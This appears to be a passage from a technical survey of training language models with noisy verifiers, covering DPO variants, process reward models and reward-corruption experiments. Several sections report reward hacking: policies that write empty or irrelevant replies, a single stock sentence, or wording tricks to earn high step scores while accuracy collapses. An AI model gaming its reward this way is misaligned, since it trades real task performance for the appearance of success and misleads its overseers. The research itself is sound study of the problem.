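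A pair of whole solutions has the usual weakness of outcome feedback. Most wrong solutions begin with sound steps, and DPO makes those less likely too. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built pairs of single steps instead:

1. The model solves a problem step by step, and an answer checker identifies solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
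3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The program keeps a continuation that reaches the right answer, and its first step becomes the preferred step.

The loss is the same, except that x now includes the correct steps so far and y_w and y_l are alternative next steps. A continuation can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so people or GPT-4 may also have to filter the preferred steps.

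With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on MATH from 61.7% to 64.7%. With 5,000 pairs each, DPO on whole solutions reached 62.5% and Step-DPO reached 64.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.8% to 55.0% with DPO and to 55.8% with Step-DPO. The difference between the two methods on the smaller model is 40 problems out of 5,000 and may be due to chance. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the approach to rewards for every step in a solution.

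### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

DPO can be run offline, on pairs prepared before training, while GRPO needs rollouts from the current policy or a very recent one. Comparing the two directly therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of fresh data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by varying how often DPO received answers from an updated policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, using the open-source answer checker Math-Verify. Their version of GRPO included the same two changes as Dr. GRPO.

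| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, all pairs from the starting model | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, generator updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

The last four rows differ by little more than the statistical error, while offline DPO is clearly behind on Math500 and NuminaMath. So most of offline DPO's disadvantage came from old answers, and updating even every 100 steps was enough to remove it. Using every possible pair in a group instead of one random pair made little difference.

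Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the extra loss term that Pang and colleagues had found crucial. The term is meant to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely, and they think it did not help because there was little such decline in their runs. DPO was also less convenient because training often diverged suddenly, and responses sometimes became very short unless they also updated the reference model.

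Two other papers also support using fresh answers. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), offline DPO considerably outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic programs, and GRPO did better still. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which DPO finds a better policy with fresh answers than with a fixed set.

### How verifier errors enter the pairs

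A preference pair depends on two verdicts, and either or both can be wrong. With the verifier from the earlier examples, which has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, and a policy that answers correctly 25% of the time, 72.7% of accepted answers are correct and 93.1% of rejected answers are wrong.

If the errors are random and the program draws the two answers independently, multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of pair. For example, 68% of pairs (72.7% × 93.1%) are in the right order. The table shows the same calculation for a hard prompt and an easy one.

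| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Policy 1% correct | Policy 25% correct | Policy 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 7% | 68% | 58% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Correct | Correct | 0.02% | 5% | 38% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 92% | 25% | 2% |

Inverted pairs, in which the verifier ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, are rare because they need both a false positive and a false negative. The other bad pairs need only one error, a false positive if both answers are wrong or a false negative if both are correct. At a 25% success rate, inverted pairs make up about 6% of the bad pairs.

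On hard prompts, false positives also create pairs in groups that have no correct answer. If the policy is right 1% of the time, a perfect verifier finds a pair in 8% of groups of eight answers. This verifier finds one in 60%, and nearly all the additional pairs consist of two wrong answers.

#### What the bad pairs do to the policy

At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so the average update is easy to calculate. An inverted pair produces exactly the opposite update to the same pair in the right order. Pairs of two wrong answers or two correct answers cancel out on average if the errors are random, because either answer was equally likely to be the accepted one. The average update is therefore 68% − 2% = 66% of what the same number of error-free pairs would give, close to the 68% for GRPO with this verifier.

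Random errors in the verifier's choices cancel out only over many different pairs. An offline run trains on a fixed set of pairs, often for several passes (Lai and colleagues used eight for their 7-billion-parameter models), and repeating a bad pair does not average out its error. Using new pairs in each round should reduce the effect of random errors, although the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

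Systematic errors do not cancel out, even with unlimited data. If a verifier tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, then when both answers in a pair are wrong, the preferred one will mostly be the one that sounds confident, and the policy will learn to sound confident.

Inverted pairs also gain influence as training proceeds. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, shows that once the policy has a margin of Δ in favour of the correct answer, an inverted pair has e^(β·Δ) times the weight of the same pair in the right order. If training has shifted the odds towards the correct answer by a factor of 100, the inverted pair has 1.6 times the weight at β = 0.1 and ten times the weight at β = 0.5, the value Lai and colleagues used for their largest model.

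The mix of pairs can affect the trained policy even when the verifier makes no errors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too simple to represent every possible ranking. DPO makes the best response the most likely when each pairing of responses occurs equally often, but the least likely when one pairing occurs ten times as often as the others. Verifier errors also change the mix, as the table shows.

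Repeating this training with the same verifier can also make the pairs less informative. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) used DPO on GSM8K and counted an answer as a success only if it also had the requested format. Before DPO, a learned format checker scored successes above failures 92% of the time. DPO raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, but the checker then scored successes above failures only 51% of the time, about chance level. The checker could still recognise the format, but 96% of the remaining failures already had the right format and failed for another reason.

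### Conservative and robust DPO

Two variants of DPO allow for wrong labels. Both assume that each pair has a correct order and that its label is flipped with a known probability ε, below one half. L(a, b) denotes the DPO loss when a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one.

conservative DPO = (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) + ε · L(y_l, y_w)

robust DPO = [(1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

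Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for the possibility that a pair is in the wrong order. With ε = 0.1, it gives 90% of the weight to the order in the data and 10% to the reverse. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(β · Δ) is 0.9, so training stops widening the margin at that point.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the robust version, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it. To see why, suppose a is truly better than b. The data show the right order with probability 1 − ε and the reverse with probability ε. Averaging the robust loss over the two cases cancels the L(b, a) terms and leaves

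L(a, b) · [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = L(a, b)

This is the loss that clean labels would give. The correction removes the bias but not the randomness, so robust DPO needs more data than DPO with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much, which is 1.6 times if 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times if 40% are.

The researchers tested the variants by training GPT-2-large, an older small model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1 and ranked each pair. They then flipped 40% of the labels in the training data. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for DPO with clean labels, 0.88 for DPO with flipped labels, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO.

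Conservative DPO probably did worse than plain DPO because it smooths labels that are already noisy. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO's average loss is lowest when the policy gives the correct order a probability of 60%. For conservative DPO, that probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, which is close to chance.

#### Why verifier errors do not fit the assumption

The film-review experiment satisfied the flip assumption by construction. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs of reviews whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so every pair had a better and a worse review, and every error they introduced was a flip. Pairs built from verdicts can violate the assumption, because both answers may be correct or both wrong. In the worked example, this is true of 30% of pairs, which therefore have no right order. If both answers are wrong, swapping them still leaves a wrong answer preferred.

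No single value of ε describes such data. Among pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, the flip rate is f · n / [f · n + (1 − f)(1 − n)], where f and n are the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. This rate is 2.7% here, whatever the policy's success rate. If the errors are random, 2.7% is the right ε for robust DPO, but the correction is then tiny, with the loss giving a weight of 1.03 to the order in the data and −0.03 to the reverse. The correction doesn't remove the pairs with two correct or two wrong answers, which have no right order, or the randomness they add.

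A developer who instead audited the pairs, found that 32% were bad and set ε to 0.32 would overcorrect. In each pair's weight, robust DPO adds to the factor sigmoid(−β · Δ) a constant ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.89, which does not shrink as the margin grows. Flipped pairs are meant to offset this constant, but the example contains too few of them, so training would keep pushing correct and wrong answers apart without limit.

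Removing pairs whose preferred answer is doubtful addresses the problem more directly, because false positives cause both the inverted pairs and the pairs of two wrong answers.

### Experiments with imperfect labels

Lin compared robust DPO with such a filter on pairs made by a real verifier. The policy was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads text and images, and the task was MMMU, a set of university-level questions. The policy wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them without the reference answers, and the program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

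Only 41% of the 230 resulting pairs had a correct preferred answer, while 12% were inverted and 47% had two wrong answers. Inverted pairs were more common than in the worked example, but there were still about four times as many pairs with two wrong answers.

The filter kept only pairs in which the judge scored the preferred answer at least 0.9. This left 121 pairs, of which 64% had a correct preferred answer, 5% were inverted and 32% had two wrong answers. For robust DPO, Lin set ε to 0.1, close to the measured share of inverted pairs.

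| Training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| DPO, judge's pairs | 50.5% |
| DPO, pairs ordered by the reference answers | 51.2% |
| Robust DPO, judge's pairs | 52.0% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 54.0% |
| DPO, filtered prompts, pairs ordered by the reference answers | 54.8% |

Correcting for flips helped less than filtering, which fits the pair calculation. But the gap between robust and plain DPO was only about three questions on a 200-question test. The evidence for filtering is stronger, since filtered pairs beat unfiltered pairs in all six combinations of three policies and two judges, by 2.4 points on average.

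The experiment gives little evidence of how much the judge's errors reduce the benefit of training, because even correctly ordered pairs barely helped on new questions. Gains were larger on the questions used for training, where accuracy, averaged over the six combinations, rose by 3.5 points with the judge's pairs and by 6.7 points with correctly ordered ones.

Lin's experiments also varied the labeller. For all three policies, the answer Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred was correct more often than the one the older Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred (41% against 31%, 78% against 60%, and 46% against 35%). But without the filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs produced the better model on new questions for only one of the three policies. The test set was small and most results came from single runs, so they don't show whether a more accurate judge helps.

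Other studies change the labels less directly. *TUR-DPO* (2026) removed the arithmetic, factual and contradiction checks used to build pairs, leaving only a judge. The pairs became slightly noisier, but the paper's method kept its advantage over the alternatives. Its results also support filtering pairs by the judge's confidence, since human agreement with the labels rose from 72% to 90% as that confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.88. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) likewise applies thresholds when it builds pairs from an error-prone verifier that checks the claims in summaries.

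In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used human preference labels for pairs of chatbot replies. The labels' true error rate was unknown. They varied ε, the flip rate assumed in the loss, from 0.1 to 0.4 while keeping the labels the same, and 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

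The film-review experiment controlled the flips but included no pairs of equally good answers. Lin's experiment used a verifier to make pairs but did not control the errors of the two judges. A direct test of the pair calculation would need to set a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates separately and then build pairs from its verdicts, which neither experiment did.

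## Rewarding individual reasoning steps

Outcome feedback makes every step of a failed solution less likely, including the correct ones. The policy also learns nothing from it when every rollout for a prompt is wrong, which is common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training.

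A process reward model could help with both problems, because its step scores can distinguish sound steps from faulty ones and nearly correct solutions from hopeless ones. But it has to learn to recognize good steps, and each way of training it introduces errors.

### Where step labels come from

The most direct method is to have people label the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) did this and produced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on steps of math solutions. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common labeling rule, based on a definition by Uesato and colleagues (2022). The annotator looks for the first significant error, which is a step that is wrong or that rules out a correct solution unless someone revises it. Steps before the error count as correct and everything after it counts as incorrect, even if the later algebra is fine.

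Human labels are expensive and still contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Some steps also have no clear label. Cui, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) that a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the annotators with sampling. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and an answer checker tests whether each completion reaches the reference answer. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one completion does, while a soft label records the share that do. According to Cui and colleagues, these estimates take about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses. Step-DPO uses similar completions to find its preferred steps.

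#### How sampling mislabels steps

Sampling eight completions from a step and labeling the step good if any of them reaches the correct answer can mislabel both sound and flawed steps. If completions from a sound step on a hard problem reach the answer 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets a bad label. If completions from a flawed step recover 5% of the time, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and the step gets a good label.

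Taking more samples reduces the first error but increases the second:

| Completions per step | Sound step labelled bad | Flawed step labelled good | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 66% | 19% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 43% | 34% | 0.23 |
| 16 | 19% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 96% | 0.04 |

For these two steps, J peaks at 0.26 with 13 completions, so no amount of sampling makes the hard label reliable.

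Soft labels improve with more samples, which eventually distinguish a step with a 10% success rate from one with a 5% rate. With only eight completions, though, the standard deviation of the 10% estimate is about 11 percentage points, twice the gap between the steps. A soft label also measures how likely a particular model is to finish correctly, not whether the step is sound. A stronger model would recover from flawed steps more often and fail less often after sound ones.

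These labeling errors are partly systematic, because correct steps are labeled incorrect more often on hard problems than on easy ones. A process reward model can average out the random errors over many examples, but it may learn the systematic ones.

#### Scores without step labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced a method that needs only a verdict on each whole answer. Cui and colleagues built it into a training procedure called PRIME. The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and its score for a response y to a prompt x is

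r(y) = β · log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is the same kind of log-ratio as in the DPO loss. Training pushes sigmoid(r(y)) towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. Because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the score splits into one term per token:

r(y_t) = β · log [π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it. Adding up the terms within a step gives a score for that step.

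The outcome labels constrain only the total credit for each answer, so they fit two reward models equally well if both give the same totals but divide the credit differently between steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other methods that don't require step labels, including FreePRM, which infers provisional ones from whether the final answer is correct. These inferred labels start out wrong for many sound steps in failed solutions.

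### Turning step scores into a reward

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them up, but this favours long solutions. Ten mediocre steps earn more than three good ones:

| Rule | Ten steps scoring 0.6 | Three steps scoring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.73 |

The product has the opposite bias. Ten steps scoring 0.9 have a product of 0.35, less than the 0.51 for three steps scoring 0.8.

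Another option is to reward each step for the change in expected success, an approach Setlur and colleagues developed in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). If a step raises the chance of reaching the right answer from 25% to 40%, it earns 0.15. A filler step that leaves the chance at 40% earns nothing, and a later step that raises it to 90% earns 0.50. The rewards total 0.65, the final chance minus the initial one, so inserting filler steps doesn't change the total. The method depends on accurate estimates of the chance of success, which are hard to get from a few samples. Each of PRIME's token rewards is similarly the change in a running score.

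#### The minimum form

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, a total called the return. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace this total with a minimum. If w is the position of the lowest-scoring step and n is the number of steps, then

return of step t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The worst step and everything leading up to it get the worst score, and the steps after it get nothing. Consider a solution whose third step is wrong:

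| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives credit to the opening steps of a failed solution and barely penalises the mistake. Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a rollout from their training, in which three planning steps came before six steps of flawed solution. With the sum, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps had negative advantages. Training on many such rollouts taught the policy to plan and never solve anything. Using the minimum instead made all nine advantages negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

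The change takes little code. The program multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, then adds up the results as usual.

Rewarding a response by its lowest step score also has a weakness: an additional step can lower that score but never raise it, so the safest response has very few steps and makes no claims that could be wrong.

### Ranking finished answers

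Much of the evidence for process reward models comes from ranking, where a model writes many solutions and the process reward model picks one. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs this way before using it for training. It reached 62.6% accuracy on MATH when choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for a majority vote.

A process reward model that ranks answers well may still be a poor training reward. Ranking selects once from a fixed set of answers, while training updates the policy thousands of times toward higher scores and so can reach answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The model that ranked MATH solutions so well eventually failed in every run that used it as the only reward. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for judging process reward models by the policies they train.

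A step verifier's errors can build up even when the policy stays fixed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that seemingly harmless errors can cause severe failures when the verifier guides generation piece by piece, because each choice affects all the later ones.

*Math-Shepherd* reports separate results for using a process reward model in training and for using it to rank answers. Training Mistral-7B on the reward model's step scores with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is derived from, raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Ranking the trained policy's answers with the reward model, which doesn't change the policy, raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%.

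### Training on step scores

In an early comparison on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps. To get sound reasoning as well, they needed step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

Later work tried to use step scores as the main reward in reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and averaged accuracy over five math benchmarks. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter math model's accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, the same model's best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when an answer checker provided the reward. The model also matched the answer checker's accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many training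 steps.

Even with the minimum, the policy began to exploit the process reward model at about step 270. It wrote empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Happy Birthday", that scored well. The process reward model scores each step without access to anything that follows, so it scores a pointless remark as if it were a harmless opening.

Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. That is 5 points higher than with the answer checker, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The other two models also did best with the mixture, by smaller margins, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

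*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same setup to compare a process reward model trained on step labels with one trained without them. The policy trained with rewards from the supervised model collapsed at around iteration 30 and wrote almost nothing. The policy trained with rewards from the unsupervised model also learned to exploit its reward, but much later, and its responses stayed longer.

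#### When the policy outgrows the verifier

Cui and colleagues measured how a process reward model's accuracy changes during training. They paired correct and wrong answers from the current policy and checked how often the model scored the correct one higher. A model trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed. Continually updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers increased its accuracy instead, and the policy improved more.

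The best starting point for the process reward model was a copy of the initial policy with no reward training. This copy gave every token a reward of zero at first, but it produced a better policy than a process reward model that had been specially trained. A process reward model's accuracy at the start was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

PRIME adds scores for individual reasoning steps to the outcome reward from an answer checker or unit tests. It needed 40% as many training steps to reach the same training reward as a run using the outcome reward alone. Each training step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so the total time was about half.

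In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a process reward model ranked pairs of responses from an agent, a model that acts over many turns, for DPO. When the process reward model had learned from only 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the process reward kept rising.

#### Replacing the outcome reward

Agrawal and colleagues tested replacing the answer checker entirely with a process reward model. Their GRPO reward was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

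| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B policy | MATH-500, 1.5B policy | GSM8K, 7B policy | MATH-500, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

The smaller policy collapsed and the larger one barely changed, but size may not be the reason. The researchers trained the 7B policy with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and let it write responses of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

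VeriGate uses the answer checker when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and uses step scores only when every answer is wrong. This gate accounts for most of the recovery. Even the product of step scores brought the small policy back to 71.0% on GSM8K when combined with the gate, while VeriGate's own scoring reached only 67.7% without it.

When the gate opens, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this normalization cancels any trick that shifts or rescales all the sums equally. It does not cancel the bias towards long solutions, because extra steps raise the sums only for the solution that contains them.

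A flawed step reward can still be better than none. In another experiment, the small policy trained on 2,969 MATH problems that it could not solve after ordinary GRPO. The answer checker gave almost no signal on these problems, and the policy trained with it finished at 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% when the reward was the product of step scores.

#### Rewards that depend on wording

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, with step scores as the only reward. When the scores came from a process reward model called Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

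To find out what was earning the reward, they rephrased the trained policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Rephrasing normally has a smaller effect, lowering scores by only 0.02 on average in a separate test on a larger Skywork model. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it can hardly reflect better mathematics, because accuracy stayed near zero.

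AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a policy this weak would probably have learned little from an answer checker either. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the reward can rise without any learning more strongly than the claim that step scores prevented learning.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so its minimum score is high.

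A policy that avoided doing any mathematics exploited the Qwen model, even though that model had looked more robust than the Skywork models in earlier tests. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched, the Qwen model's score fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.45 for the larger Skywork model. They also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions, which raised Skywork-1.5B's average from 0.24 to 0.95 but failed against the Qwen model.

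#### Verifiers that explain their judgments

Verifiers that reason in words before scoring may be harder to exploit. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies against three language models that judged solutions without a reference answer. The policies trained averaged 41.1% on three math benchmarks when the verifier reasoned about each step before judging it, 34.0% when it judged steps directly, and 33.5% when it judged only the outcome. Training with reference answers gave 38.0%.

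The result suggests that a fallible step verifier can beat a correct outcome reward, but the margin is small. Two of the three benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so the 3.1-point margin corresponds to about three AIME problems.

### Training a proof verifier and checking its criticisms

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier lists the problems it finds, identifying the faulty steps, and then gives the whole proof a single score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).

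Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs. Researchers then trained a verifier with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score. A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the criticisms were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, the rise is weaker evidence of better criticism than it appears.

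The policy then trained on the verifier's scores. It had to write a proof and grade its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (rating of the self-criticism)

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the policy correctly grades it 0 and gives valid criticisms, but nothing if the policy grades it 1. This rewards the policy for finding its own mistakes.

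As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. To generate it, the researchers had the verifier examine each proof many times. If one examination finds a flaw 30% of the time, eight independent ones find it 94% of the time. Repeated examinations also produce more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw, 57% of sound proofs will receive at least one false criticism after eight examinations. The meta-verifier therefore checked each criticism several times, and a criticism counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. A proof got a low label only when enough confirmed examinations agreed on that label, and a label of 1 when no criticism was confirmed. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human graders.

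The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, and mathematicians checked its proofs. It used a large amount of compute at test time, generating dozens of candidate proofs per problem and examining each one 64 times, so the score reflects both the training and the search.

### Whether the studies varied the step verifier's accuracy

None of these studies set a step verifier's error rates to chosen values. Several changed the verifier in other ways:

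| Study | What differed between training runs | Was step-verifier accuracy varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | outcome or step feedback | no |
| *Math-Shepherd* | training with its step scores or without | no |
| Cheng and colleagues | sum or minimum, share of reference answers | no, one process reward model throughout |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | source of the reward | only by swapping models |
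| Cui and colleagues | starting model, updates during training | indirectly, and they measured it |
| *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* | amount of data behind the process reward model | indirectly |
| Agrawal and colleagues | policy, reward scheme, two process reward models | only by swapping models |
| Tiwari and colleagues | two process reward models | only by swapping models |
| *ScalePRM* | three kinds of verifier | only by swapping models |
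| Shao and colleagues | verifier and policy improved in turn | not separately from the policy |

Cui and colleagues come closest to testing how verifier quality affects training with step rewards, because they tracked the verifier's accuracy on answers from the model being trained. But they measured accuracy on whole answers, not individual steps, and the updates that made the verifier more accurate also kept changing the reward.

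A controlled test requires correct step verdicts that researchers can then corrupt. These are hard to get for reasoning in ordinary prose, but Lean provides them for individual tactics in a proof. Researchers could flip Lean's verdicts at chosen rates and measure how much each kind of error degrades the trained policy.

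## Experiments that corrupt rewards at a chosen rate

Researchers can measure how verifier errors affect training by corrupting a trusted verifier's verdicts at a chosen rate. They then grade the trained policy on new problems using the verifier's uncorrupted verdicts, so the corruption affects the training but not the measurement.

Experiments with the same 10% flip rate can apply it differently, however. The program may flip verdicts one at a time or for a whole group of rollouts. It may draw new flips each time a prompt comes up, or repeat the same mistake on that prompt throughout training. Experiments that differ in these choices have reached very different conclusions about how much noise a policy can tolerate.

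### Four ways to flip test results

Plesner and colleagues trained models to write Python programs for MBPP, a set of short programming problems with three unit tests each. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. A response without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which they never corrupted.

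The test results for one problem form a grid with 16 rows, one per program, and three columns, one per test. The researchers flipped passes to fails and fails to passes in four ways:

- **Single results:** each of the 48 entries flips independently.
- **Whole programs:** all three results for a program flip together.
- **Whole tests:** one test's results flip for all 16 programs together.
- **Whole groups:** all 48 entries flip together.

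Each entry flips with the same probability p in all four cases, so both error rates equal p and Youden's J is 1 − 2p. The program redrew the flips each time a problem came up.

#### Why a flipped group does limited damage

When a whole group flips, a reward of r becomes 1 − r and the group mean r̄ becomes 1 − r̄. The difference between them changes sign:

(1 − r) − (1 − r̄) = −(r − r̄)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A keeps its size and reverses. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the correct answers go from +1.73 to −1.73 and the wrong ones from −0.58 to +0.58. Over many groups, the average is

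(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A = J · A

For whole-group flips, the scaling by J is therefore exact in GRPO before clipping. Flipping each program's reward independently can weaken the signal much more, especially on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, independent flips at a rate of 10% leave 26% of the average signal in a large group, while whole-group flips at the same rate leave 80%.

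Flipping the rewards of a whole group together also cannot make equal rewards differ. If all 16 programs in a group fail every test, a flip gives each of them a reward of 1, and every advantage is still 0. If each reward instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, at least one of the 16 flips 81% of the time. If exactly one flips, that program gets an advantage of +3.87, although it is no better than the others.

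Flipping a whole test can do even less harm than flipping a whole group. Suppose every program passes all three tests or none. After one test flips, the good programs score 2/3 and the bad ones 1/3. The gap and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantages do not change. They reverse only if at least two tests flip, which happens 2.8% of the time at a flip rate of 10%.

The results of training at that rate roughly match this algebra. The table gives the final validation score, the average reward from the uncorrupted tests.

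| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Whole test | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Whole program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both models did worst with the two kinds of flip applied to each program separately. But most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

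#### Separate rates for false positives and false negatives

In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues set the two error rates separately. For each group, the program made two independent decisions. With probability n, it turned all passes into fails, and with probability f, it turned all fails into passes. This can keep, reverse or erase the advantages:

| Passes become fails | Fails become passes | Advantages | Probability | If n = 20% and f = 10% |
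|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Kept | (1 − n)(1 − f) | 72% |
| Yes | Yes | Reversed | n · f | 2% |
| Yes | No | Erased, all rewards are 0 | n(1 − f) | 18% |
| No | Yes | Erased, all rewards are 1 | f(1 − n) | 8% |

The average advantage is 72% − 2% = 70% of the clean one, which again equals J. The spread around that average depends on the design, even when the error rates and J are the same. With both rates at 10%, this method reverses the advantage in 1% of groups and erases it in 18%, whereas a single decision for the whole group reverses it in 10% and erases it in none.

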